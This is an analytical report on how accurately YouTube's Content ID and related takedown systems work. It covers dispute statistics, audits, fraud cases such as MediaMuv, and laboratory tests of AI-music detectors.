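YouTube published a breakdown of what happened to 1,016,137,305 copyright claims from the second half of 2023. Uploaders disputed 4,180,335 of them and took another 94,343 straight to appeal. Of the disputes, 2,775,188 succeeded and 1,405,147 failed. Uploaders appealed only 6% of the failed disputes, bringing the total number of appeals to 179,008, of which 97,175 succeeded. In all, rights holders gave up about 2.87 million claims, or 0.28% of the total.

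YouTube counts a dispute as successful only if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond in time. The dispute fails if the claimant reinstates the claim or, rarely, requests removal of the video. YouTube doesn't mediate, so claimants decide whether their own claims were mistaken.

A court could decide a claim, but almost none get that far. TorrentFreak reports that in 2025, 10,698 claims reached the point where the rights holder had to sue to keep a video down, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit. That is at most 106 lawsuits from 2.5 billion claims.

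### Why 8.7 million undone claims are not an error rate

Uploaders won 67.42% of the 12,840,608 disputes over claims from 2025, so rights holders gave up about 8.7 million claims at the dispute stage, or 0.35% of all claims. The number of affected videos is probably smaller, since one video can receive several claims. Successful appeals would raise the number of claims given up, but in 2023 they added less than 4%.

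To turn this into an error rate, one also has to know about the claims that nobody disputed. Let *d* be the share of claims that uploaders dispute, *a* the share of disputed claims that are wrong and *b* the share of undisputed claims that are wrong. Then:

error rate = *da* + (1 − *d*)*b*

In 2025, *d* was 0.51%, so the first term could not have exceeded 0.51% even if every disputed claim had been wrong. The second term covers the other 99.49% of claims, and dispute statistics contain no information about *b*. In the next table, every successful dispute counts as a wrong claim, every failed one counts as a correct claim, and *b* takes four invented values.

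| Wrong claims among the undisputed | Wrong claims in total | Error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 11.1 million | 0.45% |
| 1% | 33.6 million | 1.3% |
| 5% | 133 million | 5.3% |

If just one undisputed claim in 100 were wrong, the true error rate would be almost four times what the disputes suggest.

Uploaders have ordinary reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. Rights holders monetise over 90% of claims, which leaves the video online, and an uploader who wasn't earning money from the video loses nothing when the claimant collects the advertising revenue. YouTube also warns uploaders of likely claims before they publish. An uploader can then cut out the disputed music, which is quicker than disputing the claim, and the claim is never counted as a mistake.

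The true error rate could be below 0.35%, even though that figure leaves out errors nobody disputed, because some of the 8.7 million claims were probably correct. A claimant who misses the 30-day deadline loses the claim even if it is valid. The 4,454 rights holders who used Content ID in 2025 faced an average of about 2,900 disputes each, or eight a day, and the biggest record companies presumably faced far more. Some will have let valid claims lapse, and others will have released them as a favour to a fan or because the money at stake was trivial.

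YouTube's tree gives a single figure for claims that owners released and claims that lapsed because owners didn't respond within 30 days. The only published clue to the split is Google's 2016 statement that owners actively agreed with 25% of disputes. If that still held, about 3.2 million of the claims undone in 2025 would be deliberate releases and about 5.4 million would be lapses. The percentage is ten years old, so the estimate is weak, but it suggests that uploaders could have won most of their disputes because owners didn't respond. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that a decision after a 30-day wait should count as in the uploader's favour at all, though it also takes the 60% success rate as a sign that claimants don't reject disputes automatically.

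Conversely, claimants may have reinstated wrong claims in some of the disputes that failed. Uploaders won 54% of appeals in late 2023 and 75% by 2025, but these rates can't simply be applied to the disputes that uploaders abandoned. People with good evidence are more likely to appeal, and more than half of the 2023 appeals came from uploaders who had skipped the dispute stage. Some claimants may also back down because rejecting an appeal requires them to file a formal removal request.

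The dispute figures mix false matches with wrongful claims based on correct matches. The rate of false matches could be far below 0.35% while the rate of wrongful claims is well above it. This distinction matters when using Content ID as a guide to AI detection, because a classifier's false positive is closer to a false match, where the software is wrong about what the file is.

### Automated claims, manual claims and the open webform

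Some rights holders can also claim a video manually when the software has missed it, but they rarely do. In the second half of 2023, YouTube recorded 1,008,498,132 automated claims and 3,723,117 manual ones. Uploaders disputed 0.42% of the automated claims and 0.97% of the manual ones. In 2024, the rates were 0.54% and 1.13%.

YouTube attributes the lower rate for automated claims to years of tuning, and TorrentFreak infers that human involvement triggers more complaints. Neither explanation follows from the numbers alone, because the software and the people judged different videos. Manual claims concern uploads that Content ID failed to catch, often because someone had altered the work or used only a short excerpt. Short excerpts are also the most likely to fall under a legal exception. A fair comparison would have people and software judge the same uploads.

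The manual claims give a partial count of the copies Content ID misses, which the dispute figures can't show. Rights holders found about 6.9 million misses in 2024. The true number must be higher, since not every owner can file manual claims and nobody searches all of YouTube. YouTube acknowledges that if the matching software is made too loose in order to catch altered copies, it will start to catch works that are merely similar.

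Content ID is open only to rights holders whom YouTube has approved, 7,626 of them in 2025. Everyone else can ask for a video's removal through a public webform. Two further tools sit between these. The Copyright Match Tool finds copies of a creator's videos and lets the creator decide whether to request removal, and the Enterprise Webform lets experienced rights holders and anti-piracy firms file requests in bulk. YouTube reviews the requests from all three and published these results for the second half of 2023:

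| Tool | Abusive requests | Invalid requests | Video removed | Removals that uploaders formally contested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public webform | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% | 1.5% |

YouTube counts a request as abusive if its reviewers think it is probably a deliberate false claim of ownership. Invalid requests are usually misunderstandings, such as trademark complaints. The abuse rate on the public webform was over 8% in early 2021, over 5% in 2022 and over 6% in 2025. YouTube cites this abuse as its reason for restricting access to Content ID, where one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos.

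YouTube often points out that abuse is more than ten times as common on the webform as in its other removal tools, the Copyright Match Tool and the Enterprise Webform. The argument for restricting access is sound, but the comparison leaves out Content ID claims. There is no matching figure for those because YouTube's staff don't rule on them one by one, although a team does look for faulty reference files.

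The Copyright Match Tool may be more instructive because someone other than the claimant checks the requests. Software finds a match, a person decides whether to file a request, and YouTube rejects about 5% of those requests. That is far higher than the 0.35% found to be wrong through disputes. But 5% would be a poor estimate for Content ID, because the tool's users know less about copyright than a record company's rights department.

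A low rate can also represent a large number of cases. Uploaders contested 9.9% of webform removals in 2025, or a little over 267,000 by TorrentFreak's calculation. This implies about 2.7 million webform removals in total, fewer than a third of the number of Content ID claims that rights holders gave up that year.

### Accuracy, fear or indifference

In its first report, YouTube acknowledged that Content ID makes errors, but cited the low dispute rate and uploaders' high success rate in disputes as reassurance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it "laughable" to conclude from the number of disputes that the system works. It argues that people who make videos for a living accept Content ID because they need YouTube's audience, and that many are afraid to dispute a claim.

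Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same YouTube figures. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* takes the 3.7 million disputes from early 2021 as evidence that overblocking is real. A reply on the same site, *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021*, stresses that uploaders disputed only 0.5% of claims and treats the hundreds of millions of undisputed claims as a sign of massive illegal uploading. The reply assumes that undisputed claims were correct, which is the point at issue.

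The EFF's claim about fear has some merit. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* advises uploaders to object only if they are confident of their rights, and warns that repeated or malicious abuse can bring penalties against a video or a whole channel. A musician with one channel and no lawyer might well let a doubtful claim stand. But the uploaders' success rate can't show whether fear deters people, because most disputes would succeed either if fear kept away all but the most confident uploaders or if wrong claims were rare and nearly always disputed.

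Between July and December 2023, uploaders contested 1.5% of removals made through YouTube's Enterprise Webform, where YouTube found practically no abuse, but only 0.41% of Content ID claims. This is rough evidence that fear is not the main thing holding uploaders back, since contesting a removal is more intimidating. The uploader must supply legal details, including an address that the rights holder would need for a lawsuit. But more is at stake in a removal, because it takes the video down and can put a strike on the account, while most Content ID claims only redirect advertising money.

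The comparison suggests that indifference explains at least part of Content ID's low dispute rate, although the two tools deal with different videos and many of the objections to removals were weak. YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of the objections it received to the rights holder. The comparison is weaker evidence about full-time creators, the people the EFF has in mind, who do lose income when someone claims their video. YouTube's totals combine them with millions of people who post a holiday film with a song on it.

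The EFF is right that a low dispute rate doesn't establish accuracy, but its own explanation also needs better evidence. YouTube could largely settle the question by having outsiders check a random sample of undisputed claims. The sample wouldn't need to be large. Among 3,000 claims, reviewers would expect to find about 3 wrong ones if *b*, the share of undisputed claims that are wrong, were 0.1%, and about 30 if it were 1%. They could check the matches by ear, but checking ownership and permission would take much longer.

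### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, along with figures on users' complaints and how many decisions they reversed. The Act itself doesn't set a formula for the error rate, and the reported rate depends heavily on which formula is used.

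Content ID's reported "error rate" could vary widely depending on how it is calculated. In 2025, successful disputes made up 67% of all disputes but only 0.35% of all claims. Checking a random sample of claims would give a third figure, which might be higher or lower than 0.35%. A platform-wide rate would also combine copyright with spam, nudity and everything else that software moderates, so a very accurate spam filter could hide the errors of a poor music detector.

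Meta and TikTok also match uploads against rights holders' material, and both publish counts of what they remove for copyright. These counts can't be compared with YouTube's 2.5 billion claims, because more than 90% of those claims left the video online and earning money. The counts also don't show how many removals were mistaken.

Two platforms that used the same formula could still report different figures for reasons unrelated to their software. If people object mainly when they have something to lose, a platform that blocks every match will receive more complaints, and probably reverse more decisions, than one that diverts the advertising revenue. The same distortion could affect figures for AI flags. If Deezer, which labels synthetic tracks, and Tidal, which will remove them, ran the same detector and it made the same mistakes on both, Tidal would probably receive more appeals and look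 less accurate.

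## Audits and cases of false copyright claims

Dispute figures leave out wrong claims that nobody contests, so researchers have looked for such claims themselves. Some checked random samples of removal requests by hand, and others uploaded recordings whose copyright status they already knew. Their results and three well-documented cases suggest that accurate matching can't prevent false claims when people register works they don't own, because the software finds copies of whatever is in its collection.

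### Removal requests checked by hand

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, online services remove material when a copyright owner asks them to. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) studied removal requests in Lumen, an archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the requests they receive. The archive gained 108 million requests between May and October 2013, and most requests consisted of a link to a single allegedly infringing item. The researchers and a team of law students randomly sampled 1,826 requests and compared the work named in each with the material at the link.

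In 4.2% of a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests, drawn from 108 million sent over six months, the copyrighted work did not match the linked material. One sender asked Google to remove a song by the singer Usher but linked to a film called *House of Usher*. Another named *An Officer and a Gentleman* but linked to *Anchorman*. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size, so 1,826 requests are enough to put the true rate between about 3.3% and 5.1%, or roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million mistargeted requests.

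The mismatch rate is probably an underestimate, because the reviewers assumed that requests were valid in the 26% of cases where the material was already gone. Among the requests they could check, the rate would be about 5.7%.

A larger group of requests, 28.4% of the sample, was of questionable validity. Many of these didn't identify the copyrighted work or the allegedly infringing material clearly enough, and 7.3% of all requests concerned a use that US law might allow. A person had to review such requests, though many may have been justified.

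These percentages don't apply to Content ID. Nearly all the requests went to Google's web search, and Google doesn't send YouTube's requests to the archive. Some senders' software also evidently searched for words in titles, a much cruder method than comparing sounds. The study is better evidence of how long automated mistakes can last when the sender faces no consequences. For example, one enforcement company, MarkMonitor/DtecNet, sent more than 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had closed the year before.

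Requests written by people had problems too. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person sent more than half of the requests in the sample, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without them, the figure falls to 36.8%.

A gift from Google helped pay for the study, though Urban and colleagues state that no funder saw the results before publication. The wider literature may also be one-sided. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021), a list of such studies, cautions that many come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. Its compiler hopes for more data from rights holders, including on infringing material that companies fail to remove.

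### Counting the videos that disappeared

Gray and Suzor (2020), in *Playing with machines*, started with 76.7 million YouTube videos and trained a language model to pick out four types: full films, computer gameplay, sport and tutorials on defeating copy protection. That left about 13 million videos. For each one that was no longer available, they recorded the explanation YouTube displayed in its place.

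Videos disappeared most often because their uploaders removed them. Account closures were the next most common cause, then Content ID blocks, and finally DMCA removals. Full films disappeared at very high rates. Gameplay videos mostly stayed up, apparently because game publishers chose not to enforce their rights. When one disappeared, the claimant was usually a music company.

Gray and Suzor did not judge whether any removal was correct, so they provide no error rate. They also could not see the great majority of claims, which leave a video online and redirect its advertising money. Their results show that removal rates depend heavily on what copyright owners want. The number of blocked videos may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the software's accuracy.

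### Uploading recordings of known status

Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, ran a small upload test in 2018. He had digitised old recordings whose copyright had expired, and played some of them in the background of a video about the project. A Content ID notice arrived within three minutes, according to Above the Law's *Takedowns Over Classical Composers Highlight Problems of Automated Content Filtering* (2018). He then opened a test account, uploaded more excerpts, and soon received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*.

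In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert applied the same idea on a much larger scale, uploading several thousand videos in private mode and recording which ones Content ID flagged. They report a 45% rate of over-enforcement (flags on videos that should not have been flagged) and the same rate of under-enforcement (protected works that went unflagged).

If each rate is a share of its own group, Content ID flagged 55% of the works it should have flagged and 45% of those it should have left alone. A flag was therefore only slightly better than chance at showing whether someone was entitled to claim the music. Yet the researchers describe the matching technology as advanced. They attribute the wrong flags to copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to, and the uneven enforcement mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. Major labels used Content ID more effectively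 than independent ones, so their recordings were better protected. The system also did not account for works protected in one country but free to use in another.

The share of Content ID claims that are wrong depends on what people upload, and it can be far lower than the 45% over-enforcement rate. Suppose the test rates held across YouTube and 1% of uploads containing recorded music used recordings that nobody was entitled to claim. Of every 10,000 such uploads, the system would flag 45 of the 100 free ones and 5,445 of the 9,900 protected ones, so 0.8% of its claims would be wrong. If 10% of the uploads were free to use, 8.3% of claims would be wrong. The audit is therefore compatible with the very low share of claims that rights holders give up after disputes. But an upload that uses an old or freely licensed recording could have a nearly one in two chance of being wrongly claimed.

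### False matches and false ownership

The claims against Kaiser could have arisen in two ways. The software may have wrongly matched his old recordings to modern performances of the same pieces. Or a company may have registered the same recordings as its own, in which case the software matched them correctly but the company's claim to own them was false.

Better software can reduce false matches, but it can't detect false ownership claims because it compares only sounds. If a fraudster supplies a musician's own song as a reference file, the musician's upload will match it perfectly.

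Let *m* be the share of claims that rest on a false match, and *w* the share of correct matches in which the claimant has no right to the work. Leaving aside uses that the law permits, the share of wrong claims is:

*m* + (1 − *m*)*w*

If matching errors make 0.2% of claims wrong and other causes make 1% wrong, about 1.2% of claims are wrong in total. Perfect matching would only reduce this to 1%. Better matching can also increase the damage, because software that finds 90% of copies instead of 60% lets a fraudulent claimant claim 50% more videos.

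Matching can help when the true owner has registered the same recording, because the system can then detect that two parties claim it. Fraudsters can avoid such conflicts by looking for music that nobody has registered. In Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), Roy LaManna of the distributor Vydia suggests that this happened to the folk musician Murphy Campbell in 2026. He thinks someone noticed that her songs were missing from the recognition databases and filed them first.

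False claims can have motives other than money. *'I terminated this channel'*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organised crime and corruption, describes bogus copyright complaints against news outlets. Facebook took down the page of one outlet, Monitori, and restored it after Monitori objected. Reporters could not trace the complainant's name or email address.

### MediaMuv and 50,000 songs

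In the spring of 2017, two men from Phoenix, the singer and video director Webster Batista Fernandez and the recording-studio owner Jose Teran, signed a contract with AdRev for their company, MediaMuv. AdRev, a rights manager, collected YouTube royalties for owners without their own access to Content ID. MediaMuv assured AdRev that it held the rights to its catalogue, and AdRev began claiming royalties on the catalogue in early May, according to the Billboard investigation *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube* (2022).

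The two men looked for Latin music that was not yet earning money on YouTube and claimed it as their own. They paid more than five accomplices a share of the royalties for finding songs. In July 2017 Batista sent AdRev and YouTube three forged contracts with companies that supposedly managed the artists. MediaMuv often claimed all the royalties on a song, whereas more cautious fraudsters take a small fraction that nobody is likely to notice.

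An employee of another rights manager spotted a wrong claim within weeks. He noticed that MediaMuv's phone line was disconnected and its Facebook page was two days old, and on 24 May 2017 he asked YouTube to investigate. YouTube replied that it would help look into it. He later found hundreds of wrong claims on his clients' music. AdRev's executives called them clerical errors and promised to correct them and repay the money. When he asked in early 2018 whether AdRev would ever require proof of ownership, an executive told him that MediaMuv knew about its errors and would not repeat them. In March, AdRev's president wrote that "we feel pretty comfortable" given the size of the catalogue compared with the number of problems.

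AdRev took the small number of complaints as a sign that most claims were valid, as YouTube does with its low dispute rate. Several hundred complaints about 50,000 titles would be a rate of about 1%, but the men had no right to any of those titles. Rights managers also had a reason not to look too closely, since they typically kept 10–25% of the royalties they collected. When Billboard published its investigation, nobody had accused AdRev or YouTube of wrongdoing.

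The scheme lasted until at least April 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men* (2021), partly because the victims couldn't see it. A fan who uploads a song can dispute a claim on the video but has little reason to. The artist who loses the royalties is not a party to that dispute and may have no access to the system that records who claimed what. The manager of the group Samuray told Billboard that the group had lost about $65,000, and that he hadn't known there was any money to lose. The thefts averaged less than $500 per title over about four years.

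Teran and Batista both pleaded guilty. *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023) put their takings at about $23.4 million and announced a 70-month sentence for Teran. Batista received 46 months. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that roughly 800 affected artists came forward and that the court ordered the men to repay $3,365,352.85. That is about 14% of what they took. Many other victims may never have learned of the theft.

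### Samantha Shokin's folk song

*How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes the case of Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician who recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. The recording drew 125,000 views on YouTube over four years. Shokin then discovered her voice in a dance track with millions of views, and learned that a company called Loopmasters had been selling her recording in a sample pack. Dozens of songs had used it. Loopmasters apologised and gave her royalties.

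In October 2026, Shokin's original video disappeared from YouTube after a company called Media Nov Records claimed to own the recording. Shokin filed two counter-notifications, the formal objections that US law provides for, and YouTube refused both. YouTube wrote that it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason and told her to contact the copyright holder. Media Nov did not reply to her or to Loopmasters.

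Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) explains that this was a removal request, not a Content ID claim, so Shokin also received a strike against her channel. Once YouTube accepts a counter-notification, the claimant has ten business days to show that it has gone to court, or the video returns. YouTube refused Shokin's counter-notifications, so the ten days never began. YouTube screens out most of the objections it receives, and many are no doubt baseless, but here the screening protected a claimant that had shown no evidence of ownership.

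Media Nov's website gave 1996 as the company's starting date, but the Irish company register gives October 2025. The company told 404 Media, Gault's publication, that it ran 500 YouTube channels. The channels that reporters examined played repetitive electronic music over AI-generated pictures. Media Nov also advertised automated takedown requests and AI recognition of its clients' music.

After 404 Media contacted the company, it asked Shokin for proof of ownership but withdrew the request minutes later, explaining that her video had "not generated revenue or received views". YouTube restored the video about 24 hours later, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026).

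Media Nov never identified the work in its catalogue that had triggered the request. A track it handled may have contained the Loopmasters sample. If so, software comparing that track with Shokin's video would have found a true match but confused the original with the copy. This is a guess, but the software could not have determined from the sound which recording came first.

The company also said it held rights connected with Philip Koutev, a Bulgarian composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. The song itself is in the public domain, but an arrangement of it can have its own copyright. Media Nov did not show that it held any rights in an arrangement, and such rights would not make it the owner of Shokin's recording.

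Shokin got her video back because a journalist asked about it. Other YouTube creators turn to publicity too. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analyses 135 videos in which creators complain about copyright enforcement, often about claims that they consider false or that ignore fair use. Because the sample consists of people who chose to complain, it shows how creators experience the system but can't be used to measure how often it fails.

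### One cartoon in Meta's image bank

Meta uses matching to enforce its own rules as well as copyright. It keeps banks of forbidden images, each stored as a hash, and its software can delete any post that matches one. In this case, no one had filed a claim, and Meta's own staff made the initial error.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest showing three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added it to a bank of images tied to criminal organisations, according to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions. The user first appealed to Meta, where a reviewer upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were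 wrong.

The software correctly matched copies of the cartoon across Facebook and removed them. Of the 215 users who appealed, reviewers agreed with 210 (98%), but each successful appeal restored only one post. The cartoon stayed in the bank of images to remove, so the software could keep removing other copies.

Meta had two safeguards against this. Two reviewers had to agree before an image could be added to this type of bank, and an automatic alert was supposed to warn staff when users won many appeals over the same image. The alert reached Meta's engineers, but nobody had removed the cartoon from the bank by the time the Oversight Board took up the case a month later. Meta then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties attached to them.

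Meta counted the removals but barred the board from publishing the total, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the system's quality. The board called the number significant even for a company of Meta's size. Without the total, outsiders cannot tell whether the 215 appeals came from most of the affected users or a small fraction of them. CDT (2022), a digital rights group that commented on the case, noted that Meta provides little public information about the bank.

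The Oversight Board asked Meta to re-examine images that produce many successful appeals, to limit how long that takes and to publish error rates for its banks. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company agreed to the first request in part. It described an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, and said it expected more of its teams to adopt it. It promised deadline standards for each bank but no universal limit. It declined to publish the error rates because, it said, a later step in the process may correct a bank's mistake.

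### Copies that escape matching

Fingerprint matching tolerates noise well, but the more an uploader changes a work, the less likely the software is to find it. Rights holders' manual claims on YouTube confirm that the software misses some copies. The 45% under-enforcement rate found by Bechtold and colleagues doesn't measure evasion, because software also misses perfect copies of unregistered works. Neither source includes the share of deliberately altered copies that goes undetected.

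AI-generated songs are harder to match because they can imitate a singer closely without containing any part of her recordings. LaManna told Music Business Worldwide that an AI version of a song would not trigger a claim because matching needs the exact recording. A noisy copy can also match, but he is right that a newly generated performance is a different recording.

### Which failures carry over to AI detection

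Classifiers largely remove the risk of false ownership claims. A fraudster has no reference file to register, and an AI flag does not send the musician's royalties to a named claimant, so MediaMuv's method would not work. False claims remain a risk for likeness detection, where someone could try to enrol another person's face or voice, which is why YouTube asks for a government ID. Forgery could also return at the appeal stage if platforms accept session files as proof that a person made a song. Some uploaders of synthetic music will fake them, much as Batista faked contracts.

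False matches in copyright claims correspond to false positives in AI detection. Anyone who opens the link can see that a claim has confused Usher with *House of Usher*, but a wrong AI-detection score looks the same as a correct one.

As in the cartoon case, a classifier can repeat one mistake across many tracks, but the mistake is harder to fix. Meta could stop the removals by deleting one entry from a bank, while a classifier's operator has to retrain it or change the threshold, and either step alters the results for other tracks. A circuit breaker could still help if the platform grouped flagged tracks by artist, label or production software and paused enforcement against a group after several successful appeals.

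Like altered copies, music from new generators can escape detection. A missing reference file leaves one work open to undetected copying, but a classifier that was not trained on a generator's output may miss nearly all of it. Training on that output can restore detection for many songs at once.

Shokin struggled to reach anyone who would examine her evidence, which could happen under either system. But a platform can correct a mistaken AI flag on its own, without deciding who owns the song.

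## Laboratory tests of AI-music detectors

The number of mistaken flags a platform has to correct depends first on its detector. Researchers can measure a detector's errors in the laboratory by testing it on tracks whose origin they already know. The best detectors make almost no errors on music that resembles their training data, but some of them wrongly flag more than half of the human recordings from an unfamiliar source.

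### Traces of the generator in the sound

A music generator works internally with far fewer values per second than a finished recording contains, so its last layers stretch a short sequence of numbers into a long one. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Deezer, shows mathematically that the usual method of stretching creates regularly spaced peaks in the sound's spectrum.

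A stretching layer with a stride of *k* inserts *k* − 1 zeros after every value it receives, which multiplies the sampling rate by *k*, and then smooths the result with a short filter. The zeros add no new sound, so the wider frequency range fills with copies of the original spectrum. That spectrum has a spike at 0 Hz, partly because the network adds constant offsets to its values, and each copy repeats the spike at a higher frequency. One layer produces ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks, counting the one at 0 Hz, so a stride of 8 produces five. The filter is usually too short to remove the copied peaks.

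Each further layer also copies the copies made by earlier layers. EnCodec, one of the neural codecs that generators use to compress and rebuild sound, has four such layers, with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together make the sequence 320 times longer. The version that produces 48,000 values a second therefore starts with 150 a second, so peaks can appear at 161 frequencies, spaced 150 Hz apart from 0 to 24,000 Hz.

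The positions of the peaks depend on the strides, not on what the network learned. The Deezer researchers trained another codec, DAC, four times: once on each of two music collections, and twice on a third from different random starting points. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, so better training data would not remove them.

The researchers' detector averages the spectrum over a whole track, which blurs the melody but preserves the fixed peaks. It then subtracts the smooth background and computes a weighted sum of the remainder, usually between 5 and 16 kHz. It detected over 99% of the music that three codecs had rebuilt and wrongly flagged 0.13% of the human originals. It detected every track from Suno v3.5 and at least 99.9% of those from two older Suno versions that it had not trained on.

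However, the detector caught only 39.8% of tracks from an unseen version of Udio, another commercial generator. The researchers suspect that Udio had changed its architecture between versions, which would move the peaks. SpecTTTra, a network with about 2,000 times as many parameters, reportedly caught 96% of tracks from that version, so the tracks evidently contained other signs of AI generation.

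SpecTTTra, like some other detectors, treats a spectrogram as an image and learns which features to use. To find those features, Liu and colleagues removed one frequency band at a time from synthetic tracks and measured how many more tracks the detectors missed. On songs with vocals, a network called ResNet18 depended heavily on frequencies around 5.6–7.2 kHz, a range containing "s" sounds and vocal overtones, which generators often reproduce imperfectly. SpecTTTra also used that range, but relied on 2.4–4 and 8–12 kHz as well. Both networks had the same training data, so the difference probably comes from their designs.

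### Familiar and unfamiliar human music

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, MUSEBENCH, contains 361,166 tracks, including 19,903 human tracks and 179,224 from ten generators. Most of the rest are processed copies and hybrids. For eight of the generators, the researchers wrote prompts from descriptions of the human tracks, so that a detector couldn't succeed on differences in style alone. They trained nine detectors on 70% of this material and tested them on 10-second excerpts from tracks held back for testing.

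Liu and colleagues then ran the trained detectors on the 8,672 pre-2010 uploads from the Free Music Archive, where every flag is a false positive. They report the share of uploads that each detector correctly left unflagged, which was 79.8% for AST. The last column below gives the false-positive rate, calculated by subtracting that share from 100%.

| Detector | Miss rate, familiar music | False positive rate, familiar music | False positive rate, pre-2010 uploads |
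|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 56.5% |
| ViT | 0.3% | 0.3% | 59.3% |
| SpecTTTra | 0.5% | 0.6% | 60.3% |
| Deezer-style | 2.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| M5 | 1.4% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| RawNet2 | 3.8% | 31.6% | 60.4% |
| Q-SVM | 34.7% | 27.4% | 44.1% |

The first five detectors are spectrogram networks. On familiar music, AST and ResNet18 reached a balanced accuracy of 100.0%, and the other three reached 99.5–99.8%. The test set had only about 1,990 human tracks, so by the 3/*n* rule even a perfect result is consistent with a false positive rate as high as about 0.15%. On the older uploads, ResNet18 wrongly flagged about 6,200 of the 8,672 tracks.

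The Deezer-style detector, which looks for the peaks described above, was less accurate than the spectrogram networks on familiar music but wrongly flagged by far the fewest older uploads. Even so, at its 5.6% error rate on those uploads, a service that receives 90,000 human-made tracks a day would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them.

Liu and colleagues don't establish why the networks failed. A likely reason is that the networks learned to recognize files from particular sources. The human training music came from YouTube and Jamendo, and a network that treats anything unlike those files as synthetic would still correctly classify every held-out track from the same two sources.

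Du and colleagues show how easily this can happen. Some generators in their collection produce only 10-second clips, while the human tracks are longer. When they trained SpecTTTra on long inputs, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human tracks. After they cut the same tracks to 10 seconds and filled the rest with silence, it flagged all of them. In another experiment, they trained a simple classifier to pick out one collection of human music from the others. It identified MagnaTagATune almost perfectly because that collection uses low-quality MP3 files.

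A detector that flags everything unfamiliar as AI can also look good at recognising unseen generators. Liu and colleagues retrained each detector ten times, leaving out a different generator each time, and ResNet18 never missed more than 0.9% of the tracks from the omitted generator. These results don't necessarily contradict the usual finding that detectors fail on unseen generators, because ResNet18 may have flagged those tracks only because they were unfamiliar. The human tracks again came from familiar sources, so the test couldn't rule this out.

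If ResNet18 flags all AI-generated tracks and 71.6% of unfamiliar human ones, a flag raises the odds that an unfamiliar track is synthetic by a factor of only 1.4. The Deezer-style detector instead tended to mistake synthetic tracks for human ones, missing 97.3% of tracks from Google's Lyria, 96.6% from Riffusion and 92.7% from Stable Audio Open when each generator was left out of its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector's good record on old human music may partly reflect a tendency to call unfamiliar tracks human.

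The two commercial products, which had not trained on this collection, did worse on the familiar music. Ircam Amplify wrongly flagged 9.0% of human tracks and missed 28.9% of AI-generated ones. It caught every Suno track in the sample but missed 93.2% of those from Riffusion. Resemble AI, a company known mainly for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of human tracks and missed 35.3% of AI-generated ones, so a track it flagged was less likely to be AI-generated than one it did not flag.

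Longer excerpts helped the weaker detectors. With 30 seconds instead of 10, RawNet2's false positive rate on familiar music fell from 31.6% to 10.7%, and M5's from 9.9% to 2.3%. The 30-second tests left out two generators whose clips are too short, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the longer excerpts.

### Ordinary processing

Most released music has been compressed, equalised and adjusted for loudness. Liu and colleagues processed synthetic tracks in similar ways and counted how many the detectors then missed. The table also includes their hybrid category, human compositions that a generator had remixed.

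| Detector | Hybrid works | MP3 | Equalisation | Loudness adjustment | Pitch and speed changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| AST | 4.8% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| ViT | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 19.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 12.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| SpecTTTra | 33.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| Deezer-style | 36.8% | 12.3% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 93.6% |
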